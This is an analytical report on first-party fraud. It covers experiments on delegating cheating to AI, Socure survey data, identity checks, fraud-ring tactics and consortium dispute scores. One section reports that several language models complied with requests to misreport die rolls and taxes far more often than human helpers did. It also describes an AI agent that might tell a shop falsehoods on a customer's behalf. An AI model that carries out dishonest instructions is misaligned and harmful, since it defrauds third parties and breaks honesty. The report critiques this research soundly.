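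### Delegating a lie to a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 experiments on whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. The first two used the die-roll task, a standard measure of dishonesty. A participant sees a die roll, reports a number from 1 to 6 and earns that many US cents. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

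In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program to do it.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Typed in each result | 95% |
| A program following rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program learning from examples | Picked one of three sets of example reports: honest, partly dishonest or all sixes | About 50% |
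| A program pursuing a goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The second experiment had 801 new participants, and those offered a program could choose whether to use it. About half used it, and their honesty rates were very similar.

Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong because people don't have to state the lie themselves. Somebody who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has spelled out the lie, while somebody who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that she never asked for it. This doesn't fully explain the results, because honesty also fell from 95% to 75% among people who had to write out every rule, which the researchers had not expected.

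The researchers assigned people to the four groups at random, so the groups should have been about equally honest at the start. About 80 in every 100 people who used the dial therefore seem to have cheated when they would have been honest if they had reported for themselves. This is fairly direct evidence that changing the tool can lead honest people to cheat.

But the dial probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers counted only the "maximize accuracy" position as honest and the other six as partial or full cheating. A participant who set the dial at random would have had a one in seven (14%) chance of counting as honest, almost exactly the rate they found. They got similar results with different labels on the dial, but that doesn't rule out careless or confused choices. The drop to 50% with the example sets is more convincing, since random choice there would have made only a third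 of participants honest.

The evidence for the cause is also indirect. The researchers asked participants about guilt and responsibility but found no clear pattern in the answers. Other explanations are possible, such as people applying different norms to a language model acting on somebody's behalf, which *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) examines.

### Asking a chatbot to cheat

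Köbis and colleagues' third study is closer to what happens with refunds, because a customer who wants help with a false complaint will usually type a request. The study asked 390 people to write instructions for reporting die rolls, once for a human helper and once for a chatbot. Participants said that about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, which is about the same as when people wrote out rules. There was no good evidence that they asked the chatbot to cheat more than they asked the human.

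In this study and a similar one on tax, human helpers who were told to cheat fully complied roughly 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models complied roughly 60% to 95% of the time. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released by the end of 2024, and current models may behave differently. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions, but a dishonest user is unlikely to add one.

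A friend might refuse to help with a false refund claim, so a chatbot that agrees to help removes an obstacle. The obstacle is small when the claim is only a sentence long, because the person could easily write it without help.

How much moral distance AI creates depends on how the customer uses it. If she tells a chatbot to write that her coat arrived torn, she has spelled out the lie, as in the rule-writing experiment. If she tells an AI agent with access to her email and shopping accounts to "get my money back", her instruction is more like setting the dial. She may never find out what the agent told the shop, in which case she might not be committing first-party fraud by Socure's definition, which requires a person to act knowingly.

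### Replications and related experiments

Köbis and colleagues' second experiment partially replicated their first, finding the same pattern in new participants. Later researchers have treated the result as sound. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), which models how AI affects cooperation, cites it as experimental evidence but does not retest it.

AI might also encourage cheating through the advice it gives. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib and colleagues, 2023), participants read advice, then rolled a die in private and reported the result. Advice that promoted dishonesty increased it by about 15%, while advice that promoted honesty had no significant effect. Knowing whether the advice came from AI or a person made no difference. *Replication Report* reproduced these results by reanalyzing the original data, so it does not show that a new group of people would behave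 the same way. If the finding holds, a chatbot or a stranger's social media post that suggests making a false claim could tempt some customers.

Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people cooperated more in a game about a shared risk when they delegated their decisions to artificial agents. It also cites an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with another person.

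Cohn's result suggests that a company's own AI could make its customers less honest. Mattei and van Wezel (2025) report in *When Customers Become Fraudsters*, written for Datos Insights, that some banks already use chatbots to handle small disputes. Customers may find it easier to lie to a chatbot than to an employee. But online refund forms also let customers avoid lying to a person, and they are much older than generative AI.

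### From a few cents to a refund

People who lie in the die-roll task also tend to be less honest outside the laboratory. Köbis and colleagues cite studies linking the task to fare-dodging, school misconduct and deceptive sales practices, and Leib and colleagues add unjustified absence from work. However, these links don't show how many people would lie to a bank for $100.

Participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying. In Socure's December 2024 survey, 59% of admitted offences involved more than $100, over 400 times as much. A larger sum is more tempting, but taking it also feels more like theft. Participants also faced no penalty for lying about a die, while a customer who lies to her bank could lose her account or, in rare cases, face prosecution.

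The tax study was more realistic because the lie had a victim. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that a 35% tax on it would go to the Red Cross. On average, they intended the chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income and a human helper to declare 85.0%. The gap is real but small, which suggests that choosing a machine over a human helper makes little difference when the lie takes money from someone else.

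The experiments also started with unusually honest people. Participants saw the die on a computer screen, which the researchers note tends to make reports more honest than a private roll. A shop often cannot tell whether the coat was torn, so a larger share of customers might lie even without AI. That would leave fewer honest people who might start cheating because of AI.

### How common cheating already was

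In Socure's October 2023 survey of 1,000 adults aged 18 to 77, 35% admitted to first-party fraud. According to Biometric Update's *Socure examines US$100B first-party fraud problem*, 10% said they had done it more than once. So about 25% had cheated only once, which suggests that occasional offenders were common before AI could have had much influence.

However, the detailed figures from that survey are inconsistent. Besides the 22% who admitted claiming a false refund, Socure reported that 21% of those surveyed had chosen not to pay off credit card bills and 20% had disputed legitimate transactions. These figures add up to 63%, but the total would be only 55% if 10% of people had done all three and another 25% had done one each. An earlier Biometric Update article gives the 22% as a share of the people who admitted fraud, which is more plausible. In that case, only about 8% of everyone surveyed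 had claimed a false refund.

In the December 2024 survey, 13% of respondents said they had committed first-party fraud over the holiday season. The headline of Socure's release said that 40% of Gen Z had done so, which is probably a mistake. *America's Naughty List*, Socure's full report on the survey, gives 40% for Gen Z, 39% for millennials, 19% for Gen X and 2% for baby boomers. These figures add up to exactly 100%, as they would if they were each generation's share of the offenders. If they were rates within each generation, four groups of equal size would average 25%, nearly twice the 13% that Socure reported.

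*America's Naughty List* does not print its survey questions, so it is hard to know what people thought they were admitting. Somebody who could not afford her card bill might say that she had chosen not to pay it. Mattei and van Wezel do print theirs. In the second quarter of 2024, Datos Insights asked 1,026 Americans with bank accounts whether they had ever disputed a transaction "knowing that you or someone in your family made it". 5% said they had done so because they couldn't pay, 6% because they didn't want to, and 12% by mistake. The last answer doesn't quite fit the word "knowing", but it separates the confused from the dishonest. The first two groups, who did it deliberately, total 11%, which is close to the 12% in Socure's 2024 survey who admitted disputing legitimate transactions.

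Online surveys can undercount offenders because some people will not confess even on an anonymous form, but they can also overcount them because some respondents click without reading. If one person in ten answered a yes-or-no question at random, those answers alone would account for about five of the 13 points in Socure's holiday figure. This risk is serious. In their tax study of 993 recruits, Köbis and colleagues removed 41 likely bots and 257 people who had written unusable instructions. Most of the 257 had misunderstood a fairly complicated task, so a simple survey should get fewer unusable responses. Socure does not mention any such screening in its description of its method.

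Socure's *America's Naughty List* found that 34% of Americans admitted to first-party fraud and 58% had never considered it. That leaves about 8% who had thought about it but held back, a small group for AI to influence. A large rise in new offenders would have to include many people who, in 2024, said they had never considered it.

### The reasons people give

In the 2024 survey, 60% of offenders gave economic hardship as their main reason, and 90% of those who cheated over the holidays cited financial pressures such as inflation and credit card interest. Offenders also blamed the companies, with 57% pointing to lenient retailers and 46% saying that large companies could absorb the cost. The share was 63% when the statement was that large retailers could afford to cover disputed charges, so the answer depends a good deal on the wording. Forty percent said they did it because it was easy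 to get away with.

People chose these reasons after the event, and some look more like excuses than causes. Retailers' leniency was a justification for 57% of offenders, but 53% of all Americans said that strict return policies make this kind of fraud more justifiable, so both leniency and strictness can apparently serve as excuses. Socure found that 91% of offenders had regretted a purchase, but so had 82% of Americans in general, which makes regret a weaker motive than the first figure suggests.

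Hardship does not explain all the evidence either. According to the release in SalesTechStar, 25% of people with household incomes above $100,000 cheated over the holidays, compared with 11% of people with lower incomes. The higher earners may simply buy more and have more to dispute, but few of them can have needed the refund to pay the rent. The share of offenders who cited hardship also rose from 34% in 2023 to 60% in 2024, while the share of Americans who admitted cheating barely changed. Either Socure changed the question or people began to explain the same behaviour differently.

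Among holiday offenders, 49% said they cheated because they had got away with it in 2023, which explains why they cheated again but not why they started. At most about half of the holiday offenders, or 7% of the people surveyed, could therefore have been cheating for the first time.

Many people who do not cheat tolerate cheating. In 2023, Socure found that 77% of respondents thought some first-party fraud should carry no legal consequences, and that 52% of Gen Z would commit it if they knew nothing bad would happen to them. The credit-scoring company FICO (2025) reported that up to a third of Americans considered lying on credit applications normal or acceptable in some circumstances. In Britain, the fraud-prevention body Cifas found that 48% of adults thought it "reasonable" to commit first-party fraud, according to TransUnion's *Looking Ahead*. All of these organisations sell or promote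 fraud prevention, and agreeing with a statement is much easier than lying to a bank. Still, the answers suggest that fear of being caught restrains many people more than conscience does. If so, AI would draw more people into fraud by making fakes harder to detect than by easing their guilt.

### Economic pressure and easy refunds

AI is not needed to explain why so many people had already cheated. Mattei and van Wezel say that false disputes have existed for more than 20 years, and they describe two periods of growth, both before ChatGPT. As people shopped online more, they disputed more faulty or missing goods and discovered that it was easy to claim fraud as well. Then the pandemic led to many disputes over cancelled trips, and social media posts explained how to file one.

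Banks still often let customers keep these refunds. Eleven banks and other card issuers told Datos Insights how they handle disputes in which the shop produces records of the same customer's earlier, undisputed purchases. On average, they held the customer liable in 64% of cases and refunded the customer in 36%, absorbing the loss themselves. The sample is small, but a customer who keeps the money about a third of the time, even when the shop has good evidence against her, has little reason to stop.

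Others put more weight on financial pressure. Mike Nathan of LexisNexis Risk Solutions, quoted by Dynamic Business, said that people with money problems are more likely to "take a loan without any intention to repay". Money problems plausibly explain unpaid loans and card bills, where the customer needs cash, but they explain less about why a well-paid shopper would falsely report a stolen parcel.

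None of the motives that Socure reported involves AI, but this is only weak evidence that AI plays no part. A person asked why she cheated will name a need or a grievance, and might not think to mention the tool she used. Hardship and easy refunds could also combine with AI. A customer who is short of money and expects no punishment may still hesitate to fake a picture, but go ahead if a chatbot offers to make it.

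Up to the end of 2024, the older explanation is clearly stronger, because most of the common frauds needed no AI and a third of Americans had already admitted to one. It is less certain for the two years since. PYMNTS's *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026) reported in December that false claims made up 4.5% of fraud dollars, roughly double their share a year earlier. High prices and lenient refunds are not new, so they would have had to get much worse to double the share in a year. AI did change quickly over that time, but the way banks label their losses may have changed too.

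The pattern across regions fits neither explanation neatly. LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2026) reported that first-party fraud had risen in a single year from 15% to 36% of all the fraud it tracks. According to Dynamic Business, the share rose from 8% to 30% in North America and from 18% to 51% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but only from 4% to 6% in Asia-Pacific, and it fell from 13% to 11% in Latin America. People in all four regions could use chatbots and had bills to pay. In the next annual figures, which The Green Sheet's *News From the Wire* carried, the worldwide share was 38.3%, only slightly higher, although AI tools had improved a great deal.

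## Why a genuine identity passes the checks

Socure's claim that offenders with genuine identities get past traditional checks, reported by Singal, is the easiest of its October claims to explain. Banks use those checks to confirm that an applicant is a real person and is who she claims to be, and an applicant who never intends to repay a loan can meet both conditions.

Suppose Betsy, the shopper who lied to her bank about an online order, applies for a credit card without intending to pay the bill. Carl applies for the same card in the name of Frank, whose details he stole. Fred applies as a person he invented, using somebody else's Social Security number.

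*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out how US government services should check applicants like these. Banks use many of the same methods. According to NIST's *Identity Proofing Overview*, a service first collects enough details to single out one person, then confirms that the details and documents are genuine, and finally checks that they belong to the applicant.

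### One application, check by check

The bank may begin by sending the applicant's name, date of birth and Social Security number to the Social Security Administration's *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service*. The service returns a yes if all three match the agency's records and a no if they don't, and adds a warning if the records show that the person has died.

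The service returns a yes for Betsy. It returns a no for Fred, because the number he gave belongs to someone with a different name. Carl also gets a yes, as long as he copied Frank's details correctly, because Frank is real and alive. The Social Security Administration has cautioned that the service "does not verify an individual's identity".

Fred may still get through at a bank that doesn't use the service. *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that fewer companies had joined than the government expected, partly because the results were hard to interpret. A bank that relies on credit records instead may find that Fred's invented person has good credit. GAO describes fraudsters who build up a good credit record before a bust-out.

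The document and selfie check comes next. The bank can also compare the details on a driving licence with state records. Betsy's licence is genuine, her face matches it, and she is sitting in front of the camera. Carl may have Frank's licence, but his face doesn't match it, so he must alter the photograph or feed the app a deepfake video in place of the camera's picture. Both can leave traces in the image. No state issued a licence to Fred's invented person, so Fred has to forge one, and the state will have no record of it.

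The bank can also text a code to the applicant's phone and check the phone's history. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* recommends checking, for example, whether somebody has recently moved the number to another device, how long the phone and email accounts have existed, whether the postal address is a virtual mailbox, and whether one computer is sending many applications.

Betsy has had her number for eight years and is applying from home on her own laptop, so nothing stands out. Carl can't receive a code on Frank's phone unless he hijacks the number, which may show up as a recent transfer. If he gives his own number, no record will connect it to Frank. Fred needs an email address and a phone account for an identity that didn't exist last year, and he may be tempted to reuse them for his other invented people.

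In September 2025, Socure announced that it would give clients direct access to more than 250 signals, including the age of an email domain, the type of phone carrier and how random an identifier looks. In a test before the launch, a financial technology company found a handful of phone carriers with fraud rates above 90%. Carrier signals work well against people who get phone numbers in bulk from the same few carriers, but Betsy probably has an ordinary phone contract.

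In one of the checks NIST recommends, the service looks up earlier reports of fraud involving the same person, data or device. The check is mainly meant to spot identity theft, but it could also expose her as a repeat offender if another company has caught her and shared the record. It will find nothing if this is her first offence.

### A correct answer to a different question

NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* lists seven ways to attack an identity check, including stolen identities, forged documents and automated applications. The closest to Betsy's case is a "false claim", in which someone attaches false information to a genuine identity, for instance by pretending to live in a state to collect its benefits. That would cover Betsy if she invented an employer. None of the seven covers somebody who gives true details and then refuses to pay, because NIST treats an applicant's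 suitability for a service as outside the scope of its guidelines.

The word "evade" is therefore slightly misleading. It fits Carl and Fred, but the checks identify Betsy correctly. Griffin is more accurate when she writes that first-party offenders "act in bad faith after passing verification". The bank makes its mistake later, if it treats proof of Betsy's identity as evidence of how she will behave. A lender also looks at her credit history, which is a better guide to behaviour, but a first-time offender may have a clean history and a bust-out fraudster deliberately builds a good one.

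Carl would benefit from a better deepfake and Fred from a better forged licence, but Betsy could have passed the same checks long before ChatGPT. Socure is right that genuine identities pass, but that isn't evidence that AI has created new offenders.

The checks may still help the bank later. If Betsy claims a thief opened the account, the bank can produce the selfie she took. Socure accepted in its 2023 report that biometrics and device records help show that a customer made a payment. They don't help if Betsy admits sending the money but says a scammer tricked her, because then nobody disputes that she sent it.

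### Identity manipulation

Betsy can also apply under her true name, date of birth and Social Security number but give a new email address or phone number, so that she looks like a new customer. Socure calls this identity manipulation.

One customer in Socure's 2023 report held 11 accounts at eight companies, opened between February 2019 and November 2021 under three email addresses. At two of the companies, the customer opened an account with one address in early 2019 and later opened a second account with a different one. A company would have recognised the returning customer by comparing Social Security numbers, but not by comparing email addresses. The customer also used the oldest address again in June 2021, so they weren't simply dropping each address after use.

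Socure at first suspected that an accomplice was making such changes. Its investigators reviewed thousands of accounts by hand and concluded that the real customer had made most of the changes.

The transactions in that study ended in December 2021, 11 months before ChatGPT came out, so people were already doing this without it. AI and automation matter to somebody who needs thousands of email addresses, but a person cheating under her own name needs only a few and can create each one by hand in a couple of minutes.

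Socure's definition covers only changes people make to avoid debt collectors before they commit fraud, but a bank that receives a new email address on an application can't tell why the applicant is using it.

Socure's Identity Manipulation Risk Score, launched in March 2025, estimates how likely such behaviour is to lead to a loss. According to the company's release in Finextra, the score identifies people who use their real identity but different emails or phone numbers to apply to several organisations. Businesses can use it when someone opens an account, makes a high-risk transaction or disputes a payment. Socure calculates it from records of more than 210 million identities, 325 million accounts and 20 billion transactions, including past disputes and account closures.

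The score is part of a larger product. Socure's sales sheet *Sigma First-Party Fraud* (2025) lists the kinds of abuse that product is meant to detect, including bust-outs, false disputes and "loan stacking" (borrowing from several lenders in quick succession).

Socure keeps the formula private, but Ori Snir gave American Banker an example of a customer the company would rate as high-risk. This person has accounts at 21 banks, had 15 electronic payments returned in a year and has disputed debit card purchases. Four institutions have closed accounts for suspected misuse, and the person's accounts last 23 days on average. That record would look suspicious to anybody, even without the person's email history. Changes of email probably help most in less obvious cases, where an honest customer could easily have a similar record.

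It is hard to judge how well the manipulation score handles those cases, because the release on it gives no false positive rate and no figure for how much of the fraud falls among the riskiest scores. For Socure's separate product against synthetic identities, Biometric Update's *Socure releases predictive risk score solution, lays out data on fraud protection* reported that the 3% with the highest risk scores contained 80% of the fraud.

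Snir also said that Socure advises banks to ask high-risk people for more evidence, such as a selfie and an identity document. Betsy would pass those checks too. The request could still expose an impostor whom the bank had mistaken for a first-party offender, and Socure suggested in 2023 that it might deter someone who was only considering fraud.

### Falling linkage in the March 2026 study

Organised groups vary emails and phone numbers on a much larger scale. Socure's *Fraudsters are Changing Playbooks* (2026), the full report on its March study, covers more than 80 million records over two years. About 40 million were legitimate, and the other 40 million were confirmed fraud or high-risk applications. Socure must have chosen this even split for its sample, since far fewer than half of all applications are fraudulent.

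Banks have long caught fraud rings through linkage, the reuse of an email, phone, address or device across applications. In an extreme case Socure describes, one fake phone number appeared on 987 applications from 207 synthetic identities in 25 states within a month. Socure's main finding is that linkage has become less common in fraud. The first two columns of figures below come from its chart, and the other columns are calculated from those.

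| Linked details | Nov 2023 | Aug 2025 | Fall in points | Relative fall | A straight line reaches zero in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and address | 55% | 45% | 10 | 18% | mid-2033 |
| Identity and email | 35% | 22% | 13 | 37% | mid-2028 |
| Email and phone | 18% | 16% | 2 | 11% | 2039 |

Biometric Update's *New report warns federal fraud controls are falling behind* reported the falls as 10%, 13% and 2%. Those are percentage points, and they understate the relative fall in email linkage, which was more than a third.

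The chart leaves out the 40 million legitimate records. If honest customers also became less likely to share an email or an address, part of the fall was not caused by a change in fraudsters' tactics. Socure had the data to check this and could have added a line for legitimate records to the chart.

A second problem is that nobody had confirmed the "high-risk" applications as fraud. If Socure's software used to flag applications largely because they shared an email, and now relies more on other signals, a smaller share of flagged applications would be linked even if fraudsters had changed nothing. Socure would need to show the same fall among confirmed cases alone.

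Socure also writes that the decline accelerated in early 2025. The dates on the chart's horizontal axis are three months apart until February 2025, but the next date is six months later, in August. If the dates are evenly spaced on the axis, the last stretch looks twice as steep as it should. The chart prints values only for the first and last dates, so readers can't check the acceleration.

### The projections to 2027 and 2032

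Socure projects from these trends that fraud will reach "near-complete email uniqueness" by 2027 and that addresses may follow by 2032. Extending a straight line through the two printed values for each gives about 5% of emails still linked at the end of 2027 and about 3% of addresses at the end of 2032. The arithmetic is reasonable if "near-complete" allows for a few per cent.

The assumption that linkage falls in a straight line is much weaker. Linkage might instead fall by the same proportion each year, so that each drop is smaller than the last. That would happen if the fraudsters who find it easiest to change do so first. About 12% of emails would then still be linked at the end of 2027, and about 19% of addresses at the end of 2032. Two values aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and the address forecast covers seven years but is based on less than two years of data.

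Fraudsters can also create as many email addresses as they like, but they need a physical address to receive a bank card or a parcel. Reuse of physical addresses will therefore probably level off well above zero. The email forecast is more believable, although banks can respond by looking for other links.

### From creation to attack in 48 hours

The claim that fraudsters now attack within 48 hours of creating an identity comes from a single campaign. In May 2025, a fraud ring bought 340 internet domains. By the end of June, it had set up 24,148 identities, each with its own email address, and submitted 35,894 fraudulent applications. Socure writes that "many" of the attacks came within 48 hours but doesn't give a number, so that speed may not be typical even of this campaign. Socure also says such work took weeks before AI, but offers no earlier campaign for comparison.

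The ring had about 71 email addresses for each domain. A bank would have found no repeated addresses, but by checking the domains it could have noticed groups of new customers whose addresses all came from domains bought a few weeks earlier. Socure similarly writes that fraudsters who adapt create new signals, though it expects that advantage to be temporary.

It is also unclear how much of this depended on AI. Biometric Update reported that the ring used AI to create the identities, but people can buy domains in bulk and submit forms by script without generative AI. Socure's account of the campaign doesn't separate the steps that used AI from those that didn't.

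Socure also describes slower operations called "identity farms", which combine real names, birth dates and Social Security numbers with email and phone accounts they control. They wait until these accounts look established before applying for bank accounts, credit or government benefits. These rings can't be relying on 48-hour attacks, so the study covers at least two different tactics.

Socure's example of a farm is a set of 20 applications made between 8 and 15 August, all with the same Social Security number, date of birth and address in Kerrville, Texas. They used 18 email addresses and 10 phone numbers. The pattern closely resembles that of the customer in the 2023 report, who also kept one identity and varied the email. The main visible difference is speed, since that customer took almost three years to open 11 accounts. A bank that received only one of the Kerrville applications would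 have had little evidence of whether it came from a thief or the identity's real owner.

### Rings and ordinary customers

The March study is mainly about professionals who use stolen and synthetic identities. In a follow-up, *World War Fraud*, Cook estimates that roughly 8,000 fraud rings are targeting the United States. Cook also reports that 15 free email providers account for more than 96% of identity-related fraud, but the figure is less striking than it sounds because a few large providers serve most honest people too.

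Rings spend much of their effort imitating what Betsy already has. For example, Socure found that the share of fraud traffic coming through home internet addresses rose from about 65% to more than 80% over the period. Fraudsters route their traffic through other people's home connections so that an application sent from abroad seems to come from a house near the address on the form. Betsy doesn't need this disguise because she is at home, so we can learn very little from a study of how rings disguise themselves about whether more people like her have started to cheat.

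Socure doesn't divide the 40 million fraudulent and high-risk records by type of fraud, so some people like her may still be in the data. An increase in their number could lower the linkage figures even if the rings changed nothing, since most would apply with an email and phone that nobody else uses. But that would lower all three measures by roughly the same proportion, and they fell by 18%, 37% and 11%. Family members who share a home might explain the smaller fall for addresses, but not the difference between email and phone. The pattern fits better with rings replacing their email addresses, which cost them almost nothing.

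## How fraud spreads across businesses and how shared records reveal it

Suppose Betsy makes one false claim at each of five companies over seven weeks. A bank can confirm who she is without learning what she has told other companies.

| Company | Date | What Betsy claims | Amount | Her earlier claims there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card issuer | 3 March | She didn't make an online purchase | $180 | None |
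| Clothes shop | 12 March | A coat never arrived | $95 | None |
| Bank (debit card) | 25 March | She didn't make a cash withdrawal | $240 | None |
| Payment app | 8 April | A stranger sent money from her account | $60 | None |
| Instalment lender | 20 April | A pair of shoes arrived damaged | $125 | None |
| **All five together** | Seven weeks | Five separate problems | $700 | |

Each company sees a customer with a clean record and a modest claim, and most would probably pay. Anybody who could see all five claims would be suspicious. The theft of Betsy's purse might explain the purchase, the withdrawal and the payment, but not the missing coat and the damaged shoes. Businesses tend to wait for repeated claims before suspecting a customer, so Betsy can avoid suspicion by never claiming twice at the same company.

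Socure describes a real customer who did something similar with a $1,700 check from the US Treasury. Over three weeks in May 2020, he tried to deposit it remotely three times at one bank and once at another. Each bank accepted it once. He spent the second bank's $1,700 on transfers and credit card payments before the check bounced. Both banks closed his accounts, but Socure thinks "probably nothing" else happened to him. That is plausible, since about half of the companies Socure surveyed in 2023 didn't try to recover money even after concluding that a customer had committed first-party fraud.

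### From members' records to a score

A consortium reveals such patterns by pooling its members' records. When Socure launched its consortium in October 2023, most of its more than 1,800 customers were already sending it account applications, along with how each account turned out and whether the company had labelled it first-party fraud. Consortium members also send payments, deposits, account closures and disputes, which they can submit through a direct software connection or in a daily batch. A daily batch would be too slow to stop someone who made all five claims in one afternoon.

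Socure then has to work out which records belong to the same person. At banks, a Social Security number can link Betsy's records even if she changes her email address. Shops rarely have one, so Socure has to match their records by name, address, phone number or card. This is less reliable because a father and son may share both a name and an address.

Many shops may not be in the pool. In December 2024, Socure listed merchants, payment platforms and sports betting companies among the participants, but in July 2025 American Banker described the members as banks, credit unions and fintechs (financial technology companies). If the shop isn't in the pool, Betsy's claim about the coat would be missing, because she made it directly to the shop.

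Next, a model scores her joined record by comparing it with the records of people whom members have already labelled as fraudsters or honest customers. Socure's 2023 study gives some of the signals. Accounts with five or more authorised users were 22 times more likely to involve first-party fraud, and the average fraudulent bank transfer was $1,631, compared with $145 for a legitimate one. Biometric Update's *Socure presents new dispute abuse anti-fraud tool* reports that the Dispute Abuse Score, launched in July 2025, also uses location and device data.

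The score's accuracy is limited by the accuracy of its labels. Socure's 2023 report calls disputes that a bank refused "a strong proxy" for first-party fraud. If a bank wrongly refuses an honest claim, the customer may therefore be labeled as a fraudster.

Members can use the score when somebody opens an account, makes a payment or files a dispute. A company might approve low-risk disputes automatically, ask a high-risk customer for more proof, or make her wait longer for her money. None of this would stop Betsy's claim of 3 March, because no other member has recorded anything against her yet. By 20 April the lender could see up to four earlier claims.

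### How large the consortium is

Socure invited 15 companies to be founding members and gave them the service free for a year. It has since published several measures of the consortium's size.

| Date | Members | Identities | Accounts | Transactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Up to 15 founders | Not given | Not given | Hundreds of millions of events |
| December 2024 | Not given | 190 million contributed, 121 million unique | 325 million | 20 billion |
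| March 2025 | Not given | More than 210 million | 325 million | 20 billion |
| July 2025 | 25 | 140 million unique, or 350 million by another count | Not given | Nearly 30 billion |

The "unique" figures best show how many people the records cover, because somebody who banks with three members can appear three times among the contributed identities. The 350 million that Biometric Update reported is slightly more than the US population, so it must count some people more than once. Coverage grew by 16% in about seven months according to the unique figures, and that growth alone would reveal more cross-company fraud.

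Ori Snir of Socure told American Banker that the 140 million were about 65% of US adults. The 2020 census counted about 258 million adults, which would make the share about 54%. At either share, a bank that joins can expect to find many of its customers in the pool.

In December 2024, Socure reported that on average 77% of members' customers also had an account at another member. This is probably an average of the members' own percentages, which counts a person once for each member they use. If each member contributed each customer once, the 190 million records include 69 million duplicates, so at most 69 million of the 121 million people (57%) were at two or more members. In the 2023 study, the average overlap was 45%.

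### How often people repeat it

In the 2023 study, Socure found that people with two or more accounts closed for first-party fraud were 189 times more likely to commit it again. The study included transactions from several large fintechs between January 2019 and December 2021.

The figure covers only people who already had at least two such closures, so it doesn't measure how many people offend for the first time. Socure doesn't give the size of this group or the comparison group's rate. If the comparison group's rate was 0.1%, about 19% of the repeat offenders offended again, and if it was 0.4%, about 76% did. The rate can't have been above about 0.53%, because 189 times anything higher would be more than 100%.

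The same study found that 30% of people with accounts at four or more participating companies had committed first-party fraud at at least one of them, as had 50% of people with accounts at six or more. These rates are hard to reconcile with the comparison group's rate of below 0.53%, unless that group held very few accounts or Socure's sample contained unusually many fraud cases.

Part of the rise from 30% to 50% is also to be expected, because somebody with more accounts has more chances to be caught cheating on one. If the chance were the same and independent at every company, a 30% rate across four companies would imply about 41% across six. Both figures include people with only one offence at one company, so they don't measure how far a person's fraud had spread.

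Socure also tested whether it could have used shared records to warn one large institution about potential offenders. It concluded that it could have done so 66% of the time, often months before their first fraud there. Its chart compares the dates on which the institution and another company detected the fraud, so the test probably covered only people caught at both. If so, the result measures how useful the consortium is against known offenders, not what share of all offenders it would catch.

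The July 2025 finding is closer to Betsy's case. Of the consumers who disputed a transaction, 15% had done so at two or more institutions within 12 months. Biometric Update also reported that about 40% of all consumers had disputed a transaction in the previous 24 months, so at most about 6% of all consumers had disputes at two or more institutions within 12 months. The 15% includes people with honest disputes as well as dishonest ones.

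### Why several disputes do not prove fraud

Some of that 15% would occur by chance. Suppose every customer is honest, has accounts at two banks and has a 12% chance each year of disputing something at each. About 40% would dispute something within two years, the same share Socure found. About 6% of those who disputed anything in a given year would have done so at both banks.

Theft would add more disputes, since someone who loses a wallet with three cards in it may have to dispute payments at three banks in one week. Waiting to report the loss can increase the amount she is legally liable for. *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook, gives the example of a man who noticed his debit card was missing the day he lost it but told his bank almost four months later. Thieves took $1,800, and the law allowed the bank to hold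 him liable for $1,300. If he had told the bank within two business days, he would have been liable for at most $50.

Yet Socure's 2023 report lists high rates of disputes at different institutions within a short time as a sign of first-party fraud. An honest theft victim who follows the rules would show the same sign. The customer's claims can help distinguish victims from fraudsters, as in Betsy's case, but the number of disputes alone cannot.

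Socure tries to correct for this. Members report which customers were victims of identity theft or scams. If a customer's identity has been stolen before, Socure replaces a first-party fraud label with "fraud-other" or "fraud-unknown". This helps people whose earlier theft is on record, but not someone whose identity is stolen for the first time and who appears to be lying about it.

A score can flag more honest people than cheats, as can a detector of fake receipts. In an invented example, 5% of 100,000 disputes are false, and each dispute comes from a different customer. The score catches 80% of the false disputes and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

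| | False disputes | Honest disputes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 4,750 | 8,750 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 90,250 | 91,250 |
| **Total** | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

About 54% of the flagged customers (4,750 of 8,750) are honest, but this share depends heavily on how common false disputes are. It would be 86% if 1% of disputes were false, and 20% if 20% of disputes were false.

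A company could flag only customers who also fail a second test. If that test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, only about 240 honest customers would fail both, along with 3,200 dishonest ones. But mistakes in shared records are often related, and a second flag from the same event adds very little evidence of fraud. For example, a stolen wallet makes an honest person look dishonest at three banks for the same reason, and a wrong label from one bank can influence the score that the others see.

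Socure's dispute score may do better or worse than this invented test. To judge the score, a bank would need to know how many honest customers it flags and how Socure determined that they were honest.

### What a bank may do with a suspicious claim

Regulation E, which covers debit cards and other electronic transfers, puts the burden of proof on US banks, as Benton explains, so a bank can't reject a claim on the basis of a high score alone. The score estimates how likely somebody is to lie, but it isn't evidence that she made a particular withdrawal.

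The bank may still consider a score. The official commentary in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors* allows it to consider the account's history, where the payment happened and any other appropriate information. If the bank rejects the claim, it must explain its findings in writing and, on request, give the customer copies of the documents it relied on. Its explanation would be weak if it had relied on little more than a score from Socure.

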